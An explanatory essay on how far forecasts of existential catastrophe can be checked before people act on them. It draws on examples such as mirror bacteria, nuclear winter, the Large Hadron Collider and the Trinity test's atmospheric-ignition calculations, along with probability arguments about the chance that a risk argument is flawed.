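# How much independent verification forecasts of existential risk deserve before action

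## What does it mean to verify a forecast of catastrophe?

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002), is a threat that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction counts only if it is premature, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. To extinction, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) adds three classes of catastrophe that humanity survives: its technology never matures, its technology matures in a dismally flawed way, or it gains good prospects that later developments permanently ruin. A war that sets civilization back by several centuries falls outside all four classes if the survivors eventually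 rebuild.

A forecast about existential risk is a warning forecast if it puts the chance of catastrophe high enough to call for preventive action, and a reassuring forecast if it puts the chance low enough that an activity may go ahead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published an analysis in *Science* of what mirror bacteria might do. Natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could be possible in ten to 30 years. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria evolved to deal with natural bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might escape both, infect much of multicellular life and spread like an invasive species. According to the World Health Organization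 (WHO) in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. They could reach that conclusion without giving a probability, because a warning forecast only has to hold that disaster is likely enough to warrant action, which can be true even when disaster is unlikely.

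In a well-known reassuring forecast, CERN, the European physics laboratory, states that collisions in its particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, "present no danger". Some people worried about what the collisions might create, since they reach higher energies than those of any earlier machine. CERN's argument rests mainly on a natural experiment in which cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other astronomical bodies at even higher energies for billions of years, and those bodies are still there.

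The same probability of catastrophe can justify action in one situation but not in another. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be a reason to cancel an optional experiment, but not a reason to act on a natural hazard that nobody can avert. The two cases have different action thresholds, where the action threshold is the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

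### Why nobody can wait for the outcome

A meteorologist who forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check those forecasts by counting the wet days, but forecasts of existential risk cannot be checked this way. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the long-term consequences of nuclear war are not a problem "amenable to experimental verification—at least not more than once". Betting does not help, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. The forecasting platform Metaculus nevertheless runs a question on extinction and asks users to trade "in good faith", as Beard, Rowe and Fox note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020).

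Survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. Beard and colleagues use the example of asteroids of a certain size that strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. At that rate, the chance of a century without a strike is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67 percent, so an analyst with a hundred years of records would most likely count no strikes and set the rate too low. Hazards that would have killed the observers cannot appear in their records, whatever the true rate. It is also hard to judge the accuracy of a forecast that people act on. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, acknowledge that if people take a high estimate seriously and reduce the danger, the catastrophe becomes less likely than the estimate implied.

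Researchers can still test the components of a forecast. Nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war when smoke and dust block the sun, depends on many measurable quantities. In the main scenario Sagan described, 1.1 percent of the material that burns in inner cities rises as smoke, a figure that fire researchers can dispute without a war. But even if researchers agreed on every component, the combination would remain untested. Sagan conceded that there was no experimental information, even from aquaria or terraria, on how cold, darkness, toxic smoke, radiation and ultraviolet light act together.

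Smaller events of the same kind test more of a forecast's model at once. In the magazine article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan recounted that his group first applied its calculations to volcanic eruptions and obtained coolings of generally a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with measurements. A drop of some 40°C is a long extrapolation from those cases. A smaller event may also lack the mechanism that matters. American and Soviet weapons tests released hundreds of megatons with no detectable effect on the climate, but Sagan argued that this did not count against nuclear winter, because the tests were spread over many years and set no fires in the desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra where they took place.

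A new technology may offer no smaller event to study, so checkers fall back on near-term predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nobody can calibrate forecasters on its arrival, so their track record has to come from questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary,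 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models reached on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The specialists had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, and the superforecasters 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. These results are a reason to distrust low numbers on near-term AI progress. They are much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts because, as Beard and colleagues point out, there is no obvious way to establish how success on short-term trends relates to success on long-term ones.

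### Five levels of checking

A reviewer can check the work behind a forecast instead of testing the forecast against events. The reviewer looks for argument failure, a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind a stated probability. Bostrom observes that when the stated risk is extremely small, the chance of a hidden flaw may easily be much greater than the risk. Checks differ in how much of the original work the reviewer takes on trust.

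| Level | What the checker does | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading the argument | Follows the reasoning and compares it with known facts | Gaps in logic, implausible assumptions, misquoted data | Programming bugs, slips inside long calculations |
| 2. Re-running the original code | Runs the same program on the same inputs | Published figures that the program does not produce, undisclosed settings | Every mistake in the program or its inputs |
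| 3. Recomputing from the same assumptions | Writes new code or redoes the derivation | Bugs and algebraic slips | False assumptions, missing mechanisms |
| 4. Building a different model | Starts from other simplifications, data or methods | Results that hang on one modeling choice | Mistakes common to both models |
| 5. Giving a hostile team the task of breaking the conclusion | Looks for any route by which the conclusion fails | Overlooked scenarios, convenient choices, unstated premises | Whatever lies beyond current knowledge or the team's access |

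Independent recomputation begins at level 3, where people outside the original team derive the result again with their own code, model or method. The levels are only roughly in order, since an attentive reader may notice a missing mechanism that repeatedly re-running the original analysis would not reveal.

Nuclear winter shows why the step from level 3 to level 4 matters. More than thirty people, including the hydrogen bomb physicist Edward Teller, discussed or reviewed an earlier version of Sagan's article. Other scientists had made half a dozen confirmatory calculations, and Soviet researchers had organized their own confirmations. But the detailed calculation by Sagan's group was one-dimensional, so particles moved up and down but did not spread in latitude or longitude. Anyone who repeated the calculation with that simplification would have got the same temperatures. Preliminary estimates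 suggested that atmospheric circulation might make the northern cooling about 30 percent milder, and Sagan wrote that an accurate three-dimensional calculation would be helpful.

A different model offers less protection against a correlated error, a mistake that several experts or models share because they share data, methods or training. A hostile team has a reason to look for such errors, but it needs an assignment, time and access to the original material, and few forecasts get this kind of review. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of external scientists, reviewed and endorsed the collider report, but an endorsement like this counts only as level 1 unless the reviewers also redo the calculations. Scientists who warned about mirror life welcomed arguments and evidence they had not considered, and the US National Academies held a workshop on the subject, with proceedings in *Mirror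 Image Biology* (2026). An open invitation is weaker than an assignment because the people best able to refute a warning may have no reason to spend a year on it.

### How people produce the numbers

How far up this scale a checker can go depends on the forecasters' method. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them from Very Low to High on rigor, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Every method scored Low or Very Low on at least one of these criteria.

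Calculation from theory covers very different practices. At its best, researchers adapt a large scientific model, such as one of the climate or of asteroid orbits, to a catastrophic case. Beard and colleagues rate this High for rigor and Very Low for accessibility, because adapting such a model takes a deep understanding of how it works. Few people can check the result for the same reason. The doomsday argument needs almost no data. It treats the present as a random point in human history, which gives a 2.5 percent chance that we are already in the last 2.5 percent of that history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, that last portion would amount to 200,000 × 0.025 / 0.975, or about 5,100 years. The astrophysicist Richard Gott therefore gives a 2.5 percent chance that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a minute, but this does little to verify the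 forecast, because the dispute is about whether to treat the present as a random point. Another version of the argument yields a 20 percent chance of extinction within a century.

Researchers get base rates by counting past events. If the record contains only small events, they fit a statistical distribution to them and extend its tail, as some have done for solar flares. If it contains none, they may multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain, such as the chance that a laboratory worker catches a virus and the chance that containment then fails. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, so nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs. Two teams applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and both results would have passed a level 3 check, but Beard and colleagues report that the probabilities were more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

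A fault tree starts with a disaster and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. An "and" gate requires all of its inputs to fail, while an "or" gate requires only one. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If a shared power supply disables both safeguards 1 time in 1,000, and each still fails 1 time in 100 overall, the chance rises to about 1 in 925. If the tree omits the power supply, a checker who only recomputes the tree won't find the error. Bayesian networks, which attach conditional probabilities to the links between events, handle such dependencies better, but only if someone thinks to include them.

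Expert opinion is the most common source and the hardest to check. About 45 percent of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's judgment without directly citing a model, data or an analytical argument. A checker can't re-run a bare opinion, but can put the question to other people or ask the same people for their reasons. The researcher David Manheim asked for reasons from infectious-disease experts who disputed that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. When he pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, only one still held that it was.

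Surveys usually then pool the answers, combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule such as taking the median. The result can depend on whether the rule is applied before or after multiplying probabilities. Suppose three experts put the probability of superintelligence at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the probability of extinction if it arrives at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, but multiplying each expert's two probabilities and then taking the median gives 0.09. Beard and colleagues prefer structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts see an anonymous summary of each other's answers and reasons and then revise their own.

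Forecasting tournaments judge people by their scores rather than their reputations. The Good Judgment Project had more than 2,000 people estimate the chances of world events and gave more weight to those who did well. Its best forecasters beat specialists and professional intelligence officers, but their advantage shrank considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead. A tournament can identify poor forecasters, but it doesn't reveal flaws in the argument behind a forecast for 2100.

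How accurate a number must be also depends on its use. Rowe and Beard note that weighing the costs and benefits of a measure requires an accurate probability, whereas ranking two dangers requires only their order, and a bound that everyone accepts may be enough to get different groups to cooperate. A figure produced to draw attention to a problem can later end up in a cost-benefit calculation, where it needs far more checking than it received.

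### False alarms and missed catastrophes

A false alarm occurs when people act to prevent a catastrophe that would not have happened. A missed catastrophe is one that happens after they judged the danger too small to act on. Forecasters can reason well and still raise a false alarm. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because people have to decide based on the knowledge they have.

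With ordinary hazards, societies sometimes miss real dangers and sometimes act on false alarms, and they learn from both errors. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since a missed catastrophe leaves no chance to apply the lesson. This is a strong reason to lean towards alarm, but it has limits, because preventive action can also do permanent damage. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one route to permanent stagnation. If a false alarm brought such a regime to power, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

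Much therefore depends on whether people can reverse their actions. Governments could lift a ban on creating mirror bacteria if evidence of safety arrived, but nobody could recall a self-replicating organism once it had spread through soil and water. A ban also seems to sacrifice little, since WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life and expects that chemical synthesis could supply the useful mirror molecules without it. Nobody is likely to be able to build the organism for at least a decade, which leaves time for the stronger kinds of check while a ban is in place.

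Nuclear winter was a harder case. Sagan wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their arsenals as quickly as possible to a small percentage of their size. Rebuilding them after a mistaken cut would have taken years, and those who dismissed such warnings held that the weapons kept the peace. If they were right, cutting the arsenals in response to a false alarm could have made war more likely. Waiting for a better model was also risky, since the arsenals remained ready for use in the meantime.

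## How does the chance of a mistake change a stated probability?

When experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if their reasoning is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe occurs either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The chance that two things both hold is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first, which turns the sum into

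P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the bar means "given that". The experts have supplied only P(X | A), and their readers have to estimate the rest.

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Even if the argument concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the chance of a flaw would still contribute one in a million.

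The formula is a weighted average, so the result always lies between P(X | A) and P(X | not A). In principle, more uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so the result is higher too. The same two assumptions barely change a stated 10 percent, which becomes 9.99 percent.

The chance of a mistake usually lowers the probability stated in a warning forecast. If a forecast of 30 percent has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is 2 percent if it isn't, the corrected probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, or 16 percent. That is enough to justify action for someone whose threshold is 10 percent, but not for someone whose threshold is 20 percent. The 2 percent is the risk a reader would believe in after learning that the forecast's argument had failed. It need not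 be low, because a flawed warning can also understate the danger. If it were 60 percent, the correction would raise the forecast from 30 to 45 percent.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an analyst needs a theory of gravity, a model that applies the theory to particular bodies with particular positions and masses, and a calculation that works out what the model implies. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many problems but not for the orbitals of electrons. If slips in the calculation are independent of the other two, then

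P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a failure of theory. He based it on the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was supplying more heat. A physicist who left out radioactivity today would make a modeling error, as did the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test, who overlooked a reaction that supplied most of the explosion's energy. A calculation error destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

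Separating the theory, the model and the calculation helps in deciding what to check. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model is adequate with probability 0.99, and the calculation is correct with probability 0.98. The argument then has about a 3.1 percent chance of being flawed. A perfect recomputation from the same assumptions would reduce this only to 1.1 percent, because it would not catch errors in the theory or the model. Longer arguments also have more places for a mistake. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, a 30-step argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, which is far more than one in a billion.

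Ord and colleagues add that modelers tend to find what they hope to find. An advocate's wish for a project to be safe, or a protester's wish for it to be dangerous, can shape the choice of model without anyone noticing.

### How often do experts make mistakes?

Ord and colleagues began their rough estimate of P(not A) with retraction rates. One analysis of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* later reported 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, about ten times the rate of 6 in 100,000. Some retractions are for misconduct, but the rate is probably still a lower bound on serious error, since a journal retracts a paper only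 after someone notices the flaw and judges it serious.

To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they used data from hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill. Typically, about 5 percent of drug administrations involved some error, and 1 to 2 percent involved a wrong dose. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found an error rate of around 88 percent. From the hospital data, they judged that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable".

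They also cited a finding that about 11 percent of statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, had already pointed out that many of the 21 faulty results from *Nature* were minor. Three came from one small table that gave 0.001, presumably meaning "less than 0.001". Jeng also found that the other main result of the study behind the 11 percent figure, an odd pattern in the last digits of published statistics, relied on a test unsuited to such data. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, then collected more data and did find the pattern, but they thought selective publication was a more likely cause than miscalculation.

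Newer counts cover more papers, and most find higher error rates. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* covers 16,695 articles. Half of them had at least one p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, that did not fit the statistics reported with it, and 12.9 percent had a gross mismatch. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 24 to 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue, had a flagged mistake that might affect the results or their interpretation. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined.

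AI counts of errors deserve little trust without independent confirmation. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they read, and the rate depended much more on the model than on the journal. A manual check found that some of the supposed errors were not errors and that others were as small as a missing decimal point.

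Attempts to reproduce results give firmer evidence. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes a project led by the Institute for Replication that covered 110 papers. Independent researchers using the original data and code could reproduce the published results 85 percent of the time. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about a quarter of the papers.

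Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that checkers reproduced fewer papers' results when they had to redo more of the original work. They got the same or nearly the same results for 88 percent of papers when they had both data and code, 73 percent when they had to write the code themselves, and 38 percent when they also had to rebuild the dataset. Part of the drop may be due to vague descriptions of methods rather than mistakes.

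Mathematicians make mistakes too, though mostly small ones. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers into a language that computers can check. Seven were false as printed, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a more serious error in a 2004 paper in the same journal. A counterexample to its main result appeared in 2006, but the paper was retracted only in 2023. *EconCSLib* (2026), a similar effort on papers about economics and computation, has found incorrect proofs of true theorems but so far no fatal mistake.

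None of these rates comes from forecasts of catastrophe, and the analogy is weak. People who write a safety report probably have more time to correct their arithmetic than a nurse on a ward, and a famous experiment attracts more scrutiny than a routine paper. But no later data will correct the mistakes in a safety report. Most of the studies count any mistake, while the formula needs the chance of a flaw large enough to change the conclusion. Even so, 1 in 1,000 seems an optimistic estimate of that chance for a single analysis that nobody outside the team has recomputed. A chance between 1 and 10 percent seems easier to defend, but that is a judgment, and a reader with good reason to trust a particular team could use a lower figure.

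### Why the most alarming estimate is usually too high

The estimates that reach the public may be biased even if every analyst is competent and unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is right on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The estimate is too high because people selected it for looking good, though the choice itself need not be bad, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

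The bias shrinks when the options really do differ in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They had put the expected disappointment at 0.22 for options one unit apart, but corrected it to 0.54 after Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). The correction did not change their qualitative conclusion.

If people hear mainly about the highest forecasts of catastrophe, the probabilities they hear should be too high on average. This bias is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which treat a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as about the same size as a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Suppose ten hazards each have a true probability of 1 percent, or log-odds of −4.60 (odds of 1 to 99), and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds. On average, the highest of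 the ten estimates will be 1.54 units above the truth, at −3.06, or about 4.5 percent, even if nobody exaggerates. An organization that commissions ten safety reviews and publishes the most reassuring one produces the opposite bias.

To account for a possible mistake, the estimate can be combined with a prior, which is a probability distribution, set before anyone sees the estimate, for how likely hazards of this kind usually are. Suppose the prior centers on 1 percent, or −4.60 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of one, and a new study puts one such hazard at 30 percent, or −0.85. If both distributions are bell-shaped in log-odds, the weight on the study is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the study's error also has a standard deviation of one, the weight is one half. The combined estimate is then the midpoint, −2.72, or about 6 percent.

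If the study's error had half that standard deviation, the study would get a weight of 0.8 and the result would be about 17 percent. With the original study, a prior centered on 10 percent would give 18 percent. If the prior and the size of the error are right, the adjustment also removes the bias from picking the hazard with the highest estimate out of many. But for an unprecedented danger, there may be no agreed class of similar hazards on which to base the prior, and people who dismiss a warning often disagree with those who accept it more about the prior than about the study.

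Applying this adjustment in full and then the argument-failure formula would be a mistake. P(X | not A) already serves as a prior in the formula, so a reader who uses both may count the same doubt twice.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a check exposes 90 percent of flawed arguments and never condemns a sound one. Of a million arguments, 1,000 are flawed. The check exposes 900 of these, so the 999,000 sound arguments pass along with 100 flawed ones. An argument that has passed therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Further checks of the same quality help as much again, provided that each catches 90 percent of whatever the earlier ones missed:

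| Checks passed | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe in the one-in-a-billion example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 90 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 million |

A check makes a much larger absolute difference to the 30 percent warning. If that argument passes, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50 to about 9 percent, and the estimate rises from 16 to 27 percent. If it fails, the estimate drops to 2 percent.

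In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, well short of 90 percent. At that rate, a review that finds nothing lowers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw only to about 1 in 3,400. Running the same model again found no more errors. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is a concern for forecasts of catastrophe, because a mechanism the modelers never considered is also an omission.

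Recomputing catches problems that reading misses. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had an AI agent try to reproduce the results of 111 computational physics papers. Though not instructed to criticize, the agent raised substantive concerns about 47 of them. Of its 88 concerns, 3 arose while it was reading and 85 after it had run a calculation. The concerns were not confirmed flaws, and the agent may have objected less while reading because it had been told to reproduce the papers. Still, the gap suggests that a reviewer who only reads a safety report will miss most of what a recomputation would find.

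Ord and colleagues consider replication the most effective way to remove many errors. They also recommend deriving the same risk independently from other theories and models. If the forecast implies a rate for smaller, more common disasters, they recommend comparing that rate with how often those disasters happen. To counter unconscious bias, they would split the assessors into a blue team that tries to judge the risk objectively and a red team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate a danger. The assessment would go through repeated rounds of criticism and revision. If the forecast warns of a danger, the red team would have to argue that the danger is absent.

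They expect that such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems too optimistic for one round of review. A thousandfold reduction takes three checks that each catch 90 percent of the remaining errors, which is hard when errors are correlated.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Any argument might be flawed, so critics have worried that the formula would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This reply is less decisive for a new experiment, because someone can usually describe a mechanism, however far-fetched, that operates only if the experiment goes ahead. The formula can't determine which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, so someone has to judge. *Big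 Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes up a related worry, that anyone could block any activity by claiming that it risks a large enough disaster. It answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, which is a good response to warnings of 10 percent but doesn't address warnings of one in a billion.

The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues accept. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong, so that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of their figure of one in a million, but still a hundred times the reported one in a billion.

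The objection that nobody can know P(X | not A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, is harder to answer. The thousandfold increase in Ord and colleagues' example depends on setting this value at 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a trillion, the estimate would stay at about one in a billion. They concede that people have very little idea what value to use, so they work out how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose an experiment could kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, and society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. P(X | not A) × P(not A) must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15 percent, and they ask the experiment's defenders to give a substantive argument for a value that low.

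Defenders of a safety argument may well have a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, for instance that a flaw in a proof of safety rarely creates a danger. But they and their critics could disagree about this probability, P(X | not A), by a factor of a million, with no experiment to settle it. Checking the argument limits how much the disagreement matters. Since P(X | not A) can't exceed 1, the possibility of a flaw can't add more than P(not A) to the risk. If checks brought the chance of a flaw down to one in a million, that possibility would add at most one in a million, whichever side was right.

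## What did physicists find when they checked whether an experiment could destroy the world?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to decide how far to trust a calculation that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, about eight of them were in Berkeley, California, discussing whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release even more energy. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the same heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

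J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled that they both thought further experiments were necessary to confirm that the air would not burn (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview, Bethe recalled that Teller very quickly accepted this, as did Oppenheimer on his return (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe had also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023).

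Bethe was a leading authority on fusion and had doubted the danger from the start, so he was well placed to find errors in Teller's reasoning. But he belonged to the same small group as Teller, and nobody had yet measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller later assigned the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, who studied it in more detail.

The mathematician Richard Hamming did another wartime check. According to the University of Seville's *Sorcerer's Apprentices*, a physicist at Los Alamos asked him shortly before the first test to check some calculations. Hamming planned to pass them to a subordinate until he learned that they gave the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. The next day he reported that the arithmetic seemed right, but that he could not vouch for the figures on how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture neutrons, because there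 had been no experiments at the relevant energies. The physicist replied that he wanted him to check only the mathematics.

Hamming published this story about fifty years later, and neutron capture is not the reaction that worried Teller, so the details may be unreliable. If the story is roughly right, Hamming checked the calculation but not the theory or the model, where a serious mistake was more likely.

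The first test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. Bethe said his only worry was that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might fail. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he expected. In October, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier, but his letter fits poorly with Bethe's memory of complete certainty.

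### Why the air does not burn

The most detailed publicly available calculation dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set it out in Los Alamos report LA-602, which stayed secret until the 1970s. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched that of LA-602.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion heats each new region faster than that region loses energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can break up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The fragments collide with other nuclei and keep them hot. Some of the energy passes to electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The three physicists compared the two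 rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation / rate of energy gain from fusion

If the safety factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

The physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. They also considered reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, in case an explosion over the ocean filled the air with steam, and concluded that these would add little.

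Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. The physicists themselves called that margin disquieting, but they had two further reasons for confidence.

To ignite the air, a fission bomb would have to burn more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb burned about one kilogram. The ball of hot air would need a radius of about 57 meters, the distance alpha particles travel through air, because they would escape a smaller ball before they could heat it. A ball that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average kinetic energy of 15 MeV, so heating them all takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of fission fuel releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heavier fragments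 stop within about 7 meters, which would reduce the fuel to about two tonnes, but the reaction that produces them releases less energy. The physicists also estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way.

The other reason was that a larger ball of hot air also loses energy faster. The X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off some of the electrons' energy. The physicists concluded that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

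Still, they ended the report by allowing for a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modeled. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Researchers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did the most important part of that work in the early 1950s, while the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. According to the history of the Oak Ridge plant Y-12, the young physicist Alexander Zucker built a particle accelerator for nitrogen nuclei, and he and Harry Reynolds measured how readily the nuclei react. The rate was too low for ignition to be a credible threat, and Wiescher and Langanke report that it was also lower than the rate assumed in LA-602. They add that, for security reasons, nobody told Zucker directly why the data mattered. Not knowing would have made him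 less likely to favour the answer people wanted, but the plant's history suggests that he knew.

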